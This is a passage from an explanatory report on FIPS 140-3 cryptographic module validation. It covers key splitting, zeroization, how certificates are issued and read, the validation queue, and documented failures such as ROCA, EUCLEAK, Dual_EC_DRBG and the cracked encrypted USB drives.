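Suppose the key is only four bits long, 1011. The HSM generates a random first component, 0110, and combines it with the key using exclusive-or to get the second component, 1101. Each officer takes one component to the branch. The encryption box combines the two components the same way and recovers 1011.

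Suppose a thief steals the second component, 1101. If the missing component is 0000, the key is 1101; if it is 0001, the key is 1100; and so on. Each of the 16 possible missing components gives a different key, and all 16 keys are equally likely because the HSM chose the missing component at random. The thief therefore learns only the key's length. With a 256-bit key, all 2^256 possibilities (about 1.2 × 10^77) remain. More computing power doesn't help, because nothing in the stolen component distinguishes the right key from the wrong ones.

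Cutting the key in half would be a poor substitute. Someone with half of a 256-bit key would know 128 bits that they shouldn't, although the remaining 2^128 possibilities are far too many to try. Half of a 56-bit key for the old Data Encryption Standard leaves about 268 million possibilities, which an ordinary laptop could try in a minute or so.

Schaffer specifies that reconstructing the key must take at least two components, and that someone who is one component short must learn nothing about the key except its length. The vendor has to explain why this is true of its method, and the tester must ask for more information if anything is unclear. Splitting a key in half would fail. Reusing the same random component for two keys would also fail in practice, because combining the two second components would reveal exactly where the keys differ.

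Each key component also needs its own login. At Level 3 the module checks the identity of the officer entering the component, and at Level 4 it does so using multiple authentication factors. These checks can't prevent two officers from colluding, or one person from using a colleague's password and card.

With exclusive-or, the bank can divide a key among five officers by generating four random components and calculating the fifth. It needs all five components to rebuild the key, so if an officer loses one that has no backup, the key is lost.

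A k-of-n threshold scheme avoids this by letting any k of n people rebuild the key. The best-known version, Shamir's secret sharing, hides the secret in a line or curve. In a 2-of-3 example with small numbers, the secret is 11 and the randomly chosen slope is 5. Starting from 11 and adding 5 each time gives 16, 21 and 26. The arithmetic wraps around at 17, so the three shares are 16, 4 and 9.

Officers 1 and 2 can find the slope by subtracting 16 from 4, which gives −12, or 5 after wrapping around. Subtracting the slope from 16 then gives the secret, 11. Officer 1 alone learns nothing about the secret, because every secret from 0 to 16 fits a share of 16 with exactly one slope. A real scheme works the same way with numbers large enough to hold a 256-bit key, and uses a curve instead of a line if three or more people are needed to recover the key.

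FIPS 140-3 does not require a threshold scheme, and its minimum of two components does not cover spares. A 2-of-3 scheme would seem to meet the requirement, since one share reveals nothing about the key. The choice between this and exclusive-or with three components depends mostly on whether the bank is more worried about collusion or about losing the key. With exclusive-or, two dishonest officers cannot recover the key, but it is lost if any component is lost. A 2-of-3 scheme survives the loss of one share, but any two officers who collude can recover the key.

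### Storing the key

Once the components are inside, the module combines them into a complete key. It may store this key in plaintext at any security level, because the physical and software defenses are supposed to keep people away from it. Many HSMs nevertheless encrypt their stored keys under one master key, which leaves them less to erase in an emergency. The module must also record which person, role or process each key belongs to.

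For software at Level 2, much of the protection comes from the operating system. The tester configures it to block unauthorized reading and modification of SSPs, then tries to read and modify them, both with and without permission, while the module is running. This tests whether the access controls work as configured, but not whether they would withstand an attacker who has found a flaw in the operating system or an administrator who turns them off.

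### Using a key without seeing it

The rules so far mostly concern disclosure, meaning someone learning the key. An attacker often doesn't need to learn it. If they take over a computer that has permission to use an HSM, they can have the HSM sign a document or decrypt a file while the key stays secret.

In September 2012, Adobe reported that attackers had broken into one of its build servers, a machine that prepares software for release, and used it to get malicious files signed as genuine Adobe software. Adobe kept the signing key in a hardware security module (HSM) and found that the attackers had not extracted it. Model weights encrypted under a key in an HSM would have the same weakness, since attackers who hijacked a server with permission to decrypt could obtain the weights without extracting the key.

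The standard covers misuse in principle. Both the 2012 and 2025 editions of the ISO/IEC standard count unauthorized use of a secret parameter as a compromise. The 2025 edition also adds unauthorized use to its definition of such parameters, which previously mentioned only disclosure and modification. But "unauthorized" is hard to apply in cases like Adobe's, because Adobe's server was allowed to request signatures and the HSM could not detect that the requests came from someone else.

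FIPS 140-3 requires control over who can call which service. The higher levels make it harder to impersonate an operator, and from Level 3 the module identifies the individual who has logged in. Schaffer's changes also prohibit switching from another role to the crypto officer role, to stop a user from gaining an officer's powers. At Level 2, software on a general-purpose operating system must keep an audit log that includes logins and the use of an officer's security functions. A log may help the bank trace misuse, but only after it has happened.

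No level requires a module to limit how many messages an authorized caller can sign or decrypt, to get a second person's approval for each one, or to check whether the content is legitimate. For signatures, the module often couldn't check the content, because a computer signing a large file usually sends it only a hash, a fingerprint of perhaps 32 bytes, and the hash of a malicious program looks like any other.

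Some modules can encrypt or sign without a request, for example by encrypting all traffic on a network link. Such a module must require two independent actions to activate this feature and must show when it is active. This rule guards against accidental activation more than against a hostile operator.

Vendors can add features that require approval by several officers, limit the number of operations, or restrict a key to one purpose. These features may matter more to a buyer than the difference between Level 3 and Level 4, but the buyer can't tell from a module's level whether it has them.

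Keeping the key in the module still limits the damage. An attacker who has a copy of the signing key can use it anywhere until everyone stops trusting it, but one who has only hijacked a server can no longer sign once the owner disconnects that server. That attacker, however, keeps any signatures already made and files already decrypted.

### Erasing the key

When the branch closes, the bank has to zeroize, or erase, the key in the encryption box. Every module must offer a way to do this for all its unprotected SSPs. FIPS 140-2 required this only for secrets, but FIPS 140-3 extends it to non-secret SSPs such as public keys. A public key left behind could cause trouble if the box's next owner unknowingly relied on it.

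At Levels 1 to 3, a module need not erase a key that is encrypted with an approved algorithm or stored inside another validated module. This exemption makes a master key useful, because a module that has encrypted 10,000 keys of 32 bytes each under one master key can make them all unreadable by erasing the 32-byte master key, instead of overwriting 320,000 bytes.

A Level 1 module can leave the erasure of keys to a person, who might wipe the computer's disk according to instructions in the security policy. The operator must be present to confirm that the procedure has worked, or control it through a remote session. Otherwise, the vendor must show why an attacker couldn't obtain the keys. From Level 2, the module must erase the keys itself, for example by overwriting them with zeros or random data, and must signal when it has finished. In September 2025, NIST removed a passage about procedural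 erasure from its guidance on that signal, because the signal isn't required at Level 1.

At Level 4 encrypted keys are no longer exempt from erasure. The module must erase every SSP and return to its factory state. The erasure must be immediate and impossible to interrupt, so that a thief can't save the last few keys by cutting the power halfway through.

The standard sets no time limit in seconds for erasing keys at any level. The vendor has to explain why erasure finishes before anyone could compromise the keys, and the tester starts an erasure to check. The speed required depends on the design, since a thief may need minutes to reach a chip under hard resin but much less for one under a loose cover.

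To test erasure, the laboratory lists the module's keys, gives the command to erase them and then tries to use each one. A key passes this part of the test if the module can no longer encrypt or sign with it. This is good evidence that the module has lost access to the key, but weaker evidence that no trace remains in the memory chip. To show that no trace remains, Schaffer requires the vendor to explain why nobody can retrieve an erased SSP, and the tester to verify the explanation.

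atsec notes that, in addition to key erasure, FIPS 140-3 requires instructions for the end of a module's life. These instructions must explain how to sanitize the module securely at Levels 1 and 2, and how to destroy it at Levels 3 and 4.

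## How a module is validated and what the certificate states

Only the CMVP can validate a module, but vendors also use weaker phrases that sound similar. According to NIST, "FIPS 140-3 compliant" means only that the vendor believes its product meets the requirements. "FIPS 140-3 Inside" can mean that the product contains a validated module, but nobody has checked that the product uses it correctly. A messaging app could contain a validated library and still encrypt some messages with other code. NIST therefore advises buyers to ask for a signed letter giving the certificate number and stating that the module provides all the cryptography in the product.

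An algorithm certificate covers less than a module validation. It shows that an implementation of a cipher computes correctly, but not how well the module protects the key.

In a validation, the laboratory checks the module against each requirement on a fixed list. Penetration testers instead look for any way in, and what they find depends on their skill and the time they have. The fixed list makes results easier to compare between laboratories, but a weakness that no requirement covers can go unnoticed.

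### From algorithm test to certificate

The Go Cryptographic Module, whose ratings appeared earlier, is a software library that supplies encryption to programs written in the Go programming language. It went through the usual validation steps.

To test a module's algorithms, NIST's Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP) supplies inputs, which the vendor or laboratory runs through the module. The CAVP then compares the returned outputs with the correct answers. Geomys, the company that took the Go module through validation, reported that the module's algorithm certificate had 3,366 rows because it covered many algorithms on many combinations of hardware and operating system.

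**Entropy assessment.** The module's random numbers need a source of unpredictability, or entropy. Since April 2022 the CMVP has issued separate certificates for these sources, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025). The vendor submits samples of the source's output and a report on how the source works. Software estimates the unpredictability of the samples, and two reviewers check the documents. Statistics alone can mislead, because a good generator's output looks random even when anyone who knows the seed could reproduce all of it. A module that needs an entropy certificate can't enter the review queue without one. Geomys had finished its algorithm and functional tests but was still waiting for its entropy certificate.

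The laboratory tests the module against the derived test requirements, the checklist in ISO/IEC 24759. If the module falls short, the vendor corrects it and the laboratory tests it again. The certificate doesn't show how many attempts the module took to pass.

**CMVP review.** The laboratory submits its report and pays a fee to NIST (Canada charges nothing). If the laboratory takes more than 90 days to answer the reviewers' comments, the CMVP puts the module on hold, and after 180 days it normally drops the module from the queue. It may also drop a module whose review takes more than two years.

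sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel module shows where the time can go. The module spent 341 days in the process, from June 2025 to May 2026. It waited 250 days for a review to begin, spent 50 days under review and then 40 days with the laboratory, which had to answer comments. The CMVP needed one day to deal with the answers.

The CMVP then assigns a certificate number and publishes an entry in its database with the module's security policy attached. The US and Canadian governments also sign a monthly list of new certificates. Buyers should rely on the database, because the CMVP updates its entries when a module changes.

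### Reading a certificate

The Go module's certificate is number 5581. The table shows its main fields as they stood in NIST's database in November 2026.

| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | FIPS 140-3 | The edition the laboratory tested against |
| Status | Active | Agencies may choose the module for new systems |
| Sunset date | November 12, 2031 | The validation becomes Historical after this date unless the vendor renews it |
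| Overall level | 1 | The lowest rating among the areas that count |
| Security level exceptions | Physical security and non-invasive security: not applicable | Areas whose rating differs from the overall level |
| Module type | Software | The module has no hardware of its own |
| Caveat | Approved mode only; no assurance about keys loaded from outside | Conditions on the validation |
| Approved algorithms | AES-GCM and others, each with the number A8028 | The algorithm certificate that covers each one |

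A certificate also identifies the module's version. A8028 belongs to version 1.26.0 of the Go module, according to Geomys. A developer who builds a program with a later version can't rely on this certificate until the CMVP adds that version to it, even if the only change is a bug fix.

The tested environments are the operating systems and hardware on which the laboratory ran the module. The CMVP allows a vendor or user, under certain conditions, to declare that the module also works on a similar system. As Hurst points out, the module is then running outside the configuration the laboratory tested. Buyers who need the stronger assurance should check that their own system is among the tested environments.

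The first part of the caveat limits the validation to the approved mode, the configuration in which the module uses only approved cryptography. If a program calls an unapproved cipher in the same library, the certificate doesn't cover that use. The second part concerns keys that the module didn't generate. If an application loads a key that an attacker can guess, the module will still encrypt with it.

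An exception can also be higher than the overall level. sec-certs' *OpenSSL FIPS Provider* shows a Level 1 certificate for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, with a Level 3 rating for life-cycle assurance. That rating reflects how the vendor develops and documents the module and does not mean that keys have Level 3 protection.

Most certificates last five years, but checking the sunset date is safer than counting from the validation date. NIST's *Certificate #5294*, for an Oracle version of the OpenSSL module, records a first validation on June 1, 2026 and a sunset date of August 24, 2029, less than three years and three months later.

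### Active, Historical and Revoked

An Active validation is current. The CMVP makes a validation Historical when it reaches its sunset date, when the module depends on another module that has become Historical, or when NIST retires an algorithm that the module uses in its approved mode. For example, modules using certain older key agreement methods became Historical on July 1, 2022, according to NIST's list of retirements. A Historical module's documents no longer reflect current guidance, though the module may be as secure as it was before. An agency may keep using it after assessing the risk.

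Revocation is more serious. A vendor can no longer cite the certificate as evidence of compliance, and according to a 2023 version of NIST's program page, agencies could no longer use a revoked module. Grounds for revocation include a security flaw, false information in the submission and serious errors in the documentation. When someone reports a flaw, the two governments and the laboratory investigate. The governments can revoke the validation, add a caveat to the entry or leave the entry unchanged. They may also alert NVLAP, the body that accredits the laboratories, if the laboratory should have caught the problem.

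### What changed on September 21, 2026

Under the schedule in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, a FIPS 140-2 validation could remain Active for five years or until September 21, 2026, whichever came first. On that date the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates became Historical because NIST retired the old edition as planned, not because it had found faults in the modules.

Corsec's *Deconstructing FIPS 140-3* quotes the CMVP as saying that Historical modules "should not be included by Federal Agencies in new procurements." But NIST supports continued use and further purchases for systems already in use. An agency that runs 20 encryption boxes with a FIPS 140-2 certificate can therefore buy another to replace a broken one, but it shouldn't choose the same model for a new system.

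This can leave a gap, as with the IBM 4770-001, the Level 4 card described earlier. NIST's list of modules in process showed two versions of the card still under review for FIPS 140-3 on November 30.

Cloud providers had the same problem. In July 2026, FedRAMP, the US program that authorizes cloud services for federal agencies, gave them three options: switch to a module already validated under FIPS 140-3, keep the Historical module, or switch early to a new module still in the queue. A provider that chose either of the last two had to record the choice as an open vulnerability. The early switch is hard to reconcile with NIST's rule that unvalidated cryptography counts as plaintext. FedRAMP seems to have judged that a recorded risk was better than forcing services to stop, although it left the decision and the risk with the provider.

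Defense contractors may have less freedom to rely on modules with Historical certificates. Allison warns in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* that such a certificate weakens a contractor's evidence in a security audit. Allison works for CIQ, a Linux company with its own module in the validation queue, so the warning is also a sales argument.

### Why vendors seek validation

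The program is enforced mainly through US purchasing rules. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) requires federal agencies to protect their information, and they must follow FIPS 140 to comply. FedRAMP and the Defense Department's rules for contractors extend the requirement to companies that handle federal data on their own computers.

Canada runs the program jointly, but the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends, rather than requires, that government departments use validated modules for protected information.

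Some buyers outside the US government evidently ask for validation too. NIST's November list includes modules from Alibaba Cloud and from Hikvision, a Chinese camera manufacturer. US agencies are not allowed to buy Hikvision's surveillance equipment, so the company would have little reason to pay for a validation if no one else asked for it.

### The queue

NIST's program page still listed more than 1,000 active validations in November 2026, but that figure probably predates the September transition. Only FIPS 140-3 validations can now be Active, and Hurst's dataset had 854 such records in December.

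The counts below come from FedRAMP, NIST, and *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (2025), a talk by Jason Lawlor of the testing laboratory Lightship Security.

| Date | Modules at the CMVP | Modules in laboratory testing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 24, 2025 | 236 | 243 | Lawlor |
| July 2026 | 285 | 234 | FedRAMP |
| November 30, 2026 | 181 | No figure | NIST |

In 2025 the main bottleneck was the CMVP's review. Lawlor estimated that the program had about 15 people and had issued seven validations in August and September. A typical Level 1 validation took about a year, including only two to four months of testing. In 2024 the CMVP had introduced interim validations, which last two years and rely more on the laboratory's work, but Lawlor reported that they had not shortened the wait much. The CMVP was planning quicker reviews for some modules, such as Level 1 software, and hoped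 to clear its queue by mid-2026.

It missed that target, but the pace picked up. FedRAMP counted 614 FIPS 140-3 certifications in July 2026. If that count is comparable with Hurst's 854 in December, the CMVP was issuing around 50 a month. The wait for a reviewer also seems to have become much shorter. On November 30, only 13 of the 172 modules named on NIST's list were waiting for a review to begin, and nine of those had waited less than five weeks. The other four belonged to SK hynix and had been waiting since 2025. About 50 modules were waiting for their laboratories to answer comments, so more of the delay now lies outside the CMVP.

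A new technology can wait more than a year for its certificate. OpenSSL released version 3.5 in April 2025 with post-quantum algorithms, which should withstand attacks by future quantum computers. In October, after laboratory testing, it announced that it had submitted the part of the library that forms the cryptographic module (OpenSSL, 2025). The certificate followed in November 2026, about 19 months after the release and 13 months after the submission. An earlier module, version 3.1.2, took longer. OpenSSL began its validation in 2022 and received the certificate in March 2025 (OpenSSL, 2025).

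Few validated modules support post-quantum algorithms. Hurst found that 23 of the 854 records, or 2.7 percent, covered ML-KEM, which establishes keys, or ML-DSA, which makes digital signatures. Seventeen were software and six were HSMs, and only 13 covered both algorithms. Six of the eight software certificates for ML-DSA dated from November, so the number is rising quickly. More are coming. SafeLogic's module, for example, was submitted to the CMVP on May 19, 2026 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*), and was still in the comment stage in late November.

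A certificate doesn't put the new algorithms into the products that agencies use. Hurst notes that some manufacturers build OpenSSL directly into their programs. Updating the server's copy doesn't change those programs, so the customer has to wait for the manufacturer to release a new version.

### Security patches

A validation covers a named version of a module, so the certificate no longer applies once the vendor patches the module's code. The vendor has to hire a laboratory again, but can often use a shorter process than a full submission. NIST's manual lists twelve kinds of submission, and the table shows the most relevant ones.

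| Route | What the vendor may change | What the laboratory or CMVP does |
|---|---|---|
| Change not relevant to security | Code that affects no security requirement | The laboratory confirms this and repeats any affected tests |
| Vulnerability fix | Only what a published security flaw makes necessary | The laboratory repeats the affected tests and runs a set of general checks |
| Algorithm transition | Only what the retirement of an algorithm makes necessary | Much the same as for a vulnerability fix |
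| New operating environment | Almost nothing in the module itself | The laboratory runs the full set of general checks on the new system |
| Rebrand | The name and appearance | The laboratory confirms that the module is otherwise identical, and the CMVP issues a new certificate |
| Update | Less than 30 percent of the security features | The module joins the same queue as new modules |

The 30 percent limit applies separately to algorithms, SSPs, services, self-tests and security states. A vendor that changes two of a module's ten security services has changed 20 percent and may use the update route. If it changes four, it needs a full submission, even if everything else stays the same.

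To make the vulnerability route quick, the CMVP handles it outside the main queue and exempts the vendor from most guidance published since the original submission. When the CMVP accepts the fix, it normally removes the old version from the certificate, unless the vendor shows that users can avoid the flaw by following the security policy. Once the old version is removed, customers who haven't installed the patch are running an unvalidated module.

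Until then, customers must either install the patch and lose the validation or keep running software with a publicly known flaw. OpenSSL released version 3.0.9 in May 2023, fixing a minor flaw that could crash programs on some Arm processors. OpenSSL (2024) announced the updated certificate about eight months later, in January 2024. That delay may be tolerable for a minor flaw, but for a serious one an agency would have good reason to patch first and deal with the paperwork afterward.

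Some validated versions never receive a patch. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* lists 57 flaws published after version 3.1.2 was released. Six were inside a cryptographic module, and one of those six affected only a later version. The certificate covered only version 3.1.2 while its successor was under review, so OpenSSL offered workarounds. One flaw lets an attacker learn about a signing key by timing signatures, and OpenSSL advises against making the affected kind of signature where an attacker could be running programs in the same data center.

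The other 51 flaws lay outside the module, so OpenSSL could fix them without affecting the validation. This is a practical reason to keep the cryptographic boundary small, and Lawlor advises vendors to choose the smallest one they can use. However, a smaller boundary means that the laboratory tests less of the code that customers depend on.

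## What a validation leaves unproved

A certificate can be accurate even when the product is insecure. The documented failures fall into five kinds. The flaw may lie outside the cryptographic boundary, in the approved algorithm, or in an implementation that passes every test. The testing requirements may contribute to a flaw, or the customer may run the module in a way the certificate doesn't cover.

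### Flaws outside the boundary

In December 2009 the German security company SySS reported that it could read the files on several encrypted USB drives without the password. The drives included Kingston's DataTraveler BlackBox, SanDisk's Cruzer Enterprise FIPS Edition and Verbatim's Corporate Secure FIPS Edition, all of which had Level 2 certificates.

SySS found nothing wrong with the drive's 256-bit AES encryption. Schneier (2010) recounts in *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked* that a program on the customer's computer checked the password and then sent the drive a string of characters to unlock it. The string was the same for every password, so an attacker who altered the program could unlock a stolen drive without the password.

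NIST initially blamed the password program rather than the validated module, according to Route Fifty's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010). But the database entry for the Kingston module, NIST's *Certificate #929* (2008), describes user authentication "independent of the host software and hardware." A drive that opens for anyone who sends a fixed string is not really authenticating its user. The password program was outside the module's boundary, but the module was designed to trust it, so the laboratory had a chance to notice the problem.

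The SanDisk drive had also passed an evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products. It reached EAL2, the second-lowest of seven evaluation assurance levels. The Australasian Information Security Evaluation Program's *Certification Report* (2009) appeared about three months before SySS announced its finding. According to the report, the drive itself compares the password with a stored reference, but the public vulnerability record, Vulners' *CVE-2010-0224*, attributes the check to the program on the computer. Either the evaluators accepted a wrong description or the drive's own check did not prevent the bypass.

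Kingston recalled its affected drives, while SanDisk and Verbatim issued software updates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure*. NIST had not revoked the certificates when Route Fifty reported on the flaw in January 2010. Kingston's certificate is now listed as Historical because NIST retired an older type of random number generator, and its entry does not mention the flaw.

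A careful buyer can sometimes spot this kind of limit in advance. NIST's *Certificate #938*, for a similar drive from Imation, has a caveat excluding the files supplied on the drive's built-in CD partition. On the SanDisk drive, that partition held the login software. SanDisk's *Cruzer Enterprise FIPS Edition Security Policy* (2011) also places these files outside the boundary and asserts that they cannot compromise the module. That may be true of the corrected drive, but a buyer could not be sure without knowing how the drive checks passwords.

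The U-Boot flaws published in July 2026 are a less certain case. U-Boot is a bootloader, the program that starts a device and loads its operating system. *Unfit to Boot* (Ivanov, 2026), from the security company Binarly, describes weaknesses in how U-Boot verifies the signature on the software it loads. U-Boot has to read parts of the file before it can check the signature, so a malicious file can trigger the flaws without a valid signature.

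Binarly found six flaws in U-Boot. Two might let an attacker run their own code, and the other four only crash the device, according to The Hacker News (2026). Most of the vulnerable code had been in U-Boot since 2013, through more than 50 stable releases. Binarly's *Null pointer dereference and potential stack buffer overflow in U-Boot* (2026), an advisory on one of the two serious flaws, warns that an attacker could in some cases gain full control of the device.

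Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*, a blog post whose author advises Binarly, reports that several validated modules use U-Boot and that in some it helps verify the module's firmware. The post does not show that any of these modules is vulnerable. One security policy identifies the bootloader only as "CNN35XX-UBOOT-4.03-03", which doesn't reveal the original U-Boot release or the vendor's changes and fixes. An attacker may also have no way to supply a malicious file to a particular device.

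No specific certificate or level is therefore to blame, and the CMVP has no clear ground to revoke a certificate. Even if the bootloader is inside the boundary, a test can confirm that it rejects an altered file and still miss errors in the code that reads the file. A buyer who sees U-Boot in a security policy can ask whether the vendor has analyzed the released firmware for these flaws. Outsiders can rarely check themselves, because HSM manufacturers seldom publish their firmware.

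### A weak algorithm with official approval

Dual_EC_DRBG was a random number generator that NIST approved in 2006. It used two fixed constants, and in 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose them could have kept a related secret number. Someone with that number and a small sample of the output could predict later output, including future keys, while the output would look close to random to everyone else.

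In September 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA) had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST then advised against using the algorithm and removed it from its recommendations in 2014. Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA holds the secret number, but users had no way to rule it out.

The best-known product was BSAFE, a software library from the company RSA, with versions validated at Level 1. Dual_EC_DRBG was its default generator, according to 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), an unsigned technical blog post. The post points out that certificates for modules using the algorithm were always accurate, because the algorithm was approved and the modules implemented it correctly.

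Better laboratory testing would not have caught the hidden weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, because a generator with such a weakness can still give exactly the answers that an algorithm test expects. A higher security level would not have helped either, since all four levels use the same list of approved algorithms. A Level 4 HSM running Dual_EC_DRBG would have protected its keys well against physical attack, but someone able to exploit the weakness could still have calculated them.

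NIST responded by withdrawing the algorithm, so modules could no longer use it in approved mode. The validation program depends on NIST choosing sound algorithms, and only outside cryptographers can check that choice independently.

### Implementations that pass the tests

An RSA private key depends on two large secret prime numbers. The public key contains their product, and the key is secure only if nobody can work out the primes from it. In 2017, researchers found that chips from the German chipmaker Infineon Technologies generated primes from far too small a set, a flaw that became known as ROCA.

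In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long, which should leave close to 2^256 possibilities. Nemec, Sys and colleagues report in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* that Infineon's library chose from about 2^99. An attacker could also use the known structure of the primes to avoid trying every possibility. The table gives the researchers' estimates of the maximum computing time needed to recover a private key from the public key alone.

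| Key length | Time on one processor core | Cost of rented computers |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 2 hours | 6 cents |
| 1,024 bits | 97 days | $76 |
| 2,048 bits | 141 years | About $40,000 |

On average the attack would take half as long, and an attacker could divide the work among thousands of processors. The 2,048-bit keys mattered most because they were in common use. The attack was not practical against 3,072-bit or 4,096-bit keys.

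Nemec and colleagues found the pattern by analyzing many keys exported from Infineon cards and tokens, without seeing the library's code. Infineon had submitted the library for certification as compiled files, without source code. Source code might have helped an evaluator spot the problem, but the evaluator would still have had to recognize that the method was dangerous.

A laboratory's ordinary functional tests could not reveal the flaw, because the weak keys were built from real primes and encrypted and decrypted correctly. Infineon's library lost randomness when it turned random bits into primes; the source of those bits was not at fault.

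The affected devices included products with FIPS 140-2 validations and Common Criteria certificates at EAL5 or above. Nemec and colleagues estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected. In a random sample of Estonian citizens' keys, more than half of those for regular identity cards were vulnerable, and Estonia later suspended the cards. About a quarter of the 41 laptop models the researchers tested contained a security chip that generated weak keys.

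Many products, with different FIPS levels and separate certificates, used the library, so revoking a single certificate would not have dealt with ROCA. The flaw also affected only part of what a product did. In the YubiKey 4, a small security key for logging in and signing, only RSA keys generated on the device were at risk, according to Yubico's *Security advisory YSA-2017-01* (2017).

Infineon's library also contained EUCLEAK, a flaw in how it computed digital signatures, which the security company NinjaLab published in September 2024. The time one step of the calculation took varied with secret data. An attacker could measure this variation through the chip's electromagnetic radiation and work out the private key. The signatures were correct, so testing the algorithm's outputs would not reveal the leak.

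NinjaLab first studied a smart card platform built on a similar chip, then demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci. The security company NCC Group later reproduced it (Kondziela, *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, 2025). The attack is expensive and needs physical access to the YubiKey. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024) rates its severity at 4.9 out of 10 and lists the YubiHSM 2, a small HSM, among the affected products.

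According to 808bits, EUCLEAK also affected the FIPS versions of the YubiKey 5 and the YubiHSM 2. The YubiKey 5 FIPS series had been validated at up to Level 2 overall, with Level 3 for physical security. Customers could not update a YubiKey's firmware, so they had to replace the key to remove the flaw. Any of these FIPS 140-2 certificates still Active in September 2026 became Historical in the general transition, so Historical status is not evidence of a response to EUCLEAK.

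The CMVP has never set a common pass mark for leaks of this kind, so it is not surprising that FIPS 140 missed one. The result is more worrying for the Common Criteria, whose evaluators are supposed to look for such leaks but missed the flaw in about 80 evaluations over 14 years. According to a passage from NinjaLab's paper, quoted by a reader in the comments on Schneier's *YubiKey Side-Channel Attack* (2024), these evaluations were at the top two of the scheme's five levels of vulnerability analysis. More demanding tests would probably catch more leaks, but passing them would still not prove that a chip has none.

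### When testing requirements contribute to a flaw

In 2019, the self-tests that every module must run made Yubico's FIPS keys less secure than its ordinary ones. After each power-up, the memory that supplied random values held some predictable data left over from the self-tests. The first operations used up this data, and later operations were sound.

The flaw could leave up to 80 predictable bits in an RSA key of at least 2,048 bits, which Yubico did not consider an immediate danger. The flaw was much more serious for ECDSA, a signature method that needs a fresh secret number for each signature. Up to 80 of that number's 256 bits could be predictable, and an attacker who collected several such signatures might be able to reconstruct the private key.

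Yubico found the problem itself in mid-March 2019 and released corrected firmware on April 30, according to its *Security advisory YSA-2019-02* (2019). It replaced customers' keys and reported no known attacks. The new firmware was still going through validation when the advisory appeared in June, so customers who needed a validated key may have had to wait.

NIST's *Certificate #3204* (2018) rates the faulty module at Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security. The certificate is now revoked, for the stated reason that "the firmware versions have a security flaw." The initial validation in June 2018 did not catch the flaw, and an update in February 2019 probably did not either. The program acted on the flaw only after the vendor had found it.

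The FIPS standard required self-tests, but it did not require Yubico to leave the test data where the next operation would use it as random numbers. A more careful programmer could have met the requirement safely, so 808bits goes too far in blaming the FIPS requirements for the flaw. Still, each required feature adds code that can contain mistakes, and only the FIPS series had this one.

### Modules used outside their certificates

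Some customers deliberately turn approved mode off. 808bits quotes a sales engineer at a large HSM manufacturer as saying that more than 90 percent of customers who buy FIPS-enabled HSMs do this. The figure is weak evidence, because it is a secondhand remark about one company's customers. But customers could plausibly have reason to turn the mode off, since it can block functions they need, such as the method Bitcoin wallets use to derive keys.

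Customers can also leave the approved mode by accident. The 2019 YubiKey FIPS series included U2F, a function for logging in to websites. Resetting U2F to its factory settings permanently prevented the whole device from returning to approved mode, according to the technical manual quoted in Yubico's advisory. An employee might do this while preparing a used key for a new colleague. The key would still work and still have "FIPS" printed on it.

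A firmware update can have a similar effect under other schemes. For example, the Australasian report on the SanDisk drive warned that changing the firmware would take the drive outside the evaluated configuration.

A device may even be altered on its way to the customer. Swierczynski, Fyrbiak and colleagues (2015) studied how someone who intercepted a delivery could tamper with a Level 2 Kingston USB drive. They inserted a hidden malicious change into the chip that encrypted the user's files. The certificate still described the drive as Kingston had made it, so it didn't cover the altered drive.

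The Australasian evaluators had considered this risk for the SanDisk drive. They advised customers to order in multiples of 20, because the drives left the warehouse in sealed cartons of 20 and distributors opened the cartons to fill smaller orders.

The CMVP normally has no reason to revoke a certificate in these cases, because nothing is wrong with the version and mode that the laboratory tested. A validation does not include a check of the customer's own device, so someone has to do that separately.

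### Evidence that testing helps

These failures are easier to find than the program's successes, because a flaw that a laboratory catches before validation rarely becomes public. In the early 2000s, NIST published testing laboratory figures showing that vendors had corrected security flaws in about 48 percent of modules and 27 percent of algorithm implementations during testing. NIST concluded that without the program, agencies would have had only about an even chance of buying correctly implemented cryptography.

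That conclusion is a little too strong. Some vendors may have submitted unfinished products expecting the laboratory to find mistakes, some of which they would have corrected anyway. The percentages also don't show how serious the flaws were. But even if only a minority were serious, the laboratories found problems that vendors had missed in products they considered ready to test.

The figures are also old. *A Comparison of the Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (Snouffer and Lee, 2001) reports that the program had validated just over 175 modules from more than 40 vendors by July 2001. Many vendors now build on established libraries, so laboratories may find fewer basic errors. Updated figures would be much better evidence of what testing contributes today.

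The program may also have kept some bad products from reaching the laboratory. Before it existed, buyers had little protection against a company that sold a secret homemade cipher and called it unbreakable. Such a product cannot pass FIPS 140 because its cipher is not approved. The mostly critical 808bits credits the program with eliminating a generation of fraudulent or worthless cryptography, and considers a rule against buying unvalidated products a sensible minimum. There is no count of the products that disappeared, but the argument is plausible because US agencies were large customers.

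The failure cases do not show that unvalidated products are safer. Route Fifty reported that several unvalidated drives from the same three manufacturers also had the 2010 password flaw, so choosing those would not have helped buyers avoid it. But customers who bought an ordinary YubiKey in 2019 were better off than those who bought the FIPS version. A fair test would compare how often serious flaws appear in similar validated and unvalidated products, and there are too few cases here to do that.

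Schneier's 2010 criticism was mainly about how buyers interpret certificates. In his view, a Level 2 certificate means only that a product uses certain good algorithms and has some tamper resistance and tamper evidence. His description omits requirements such as role checks and self-tests, but he was right that companies benefit when customers read "certified" as "secure."

### Whether the rules hamper verified cryptography

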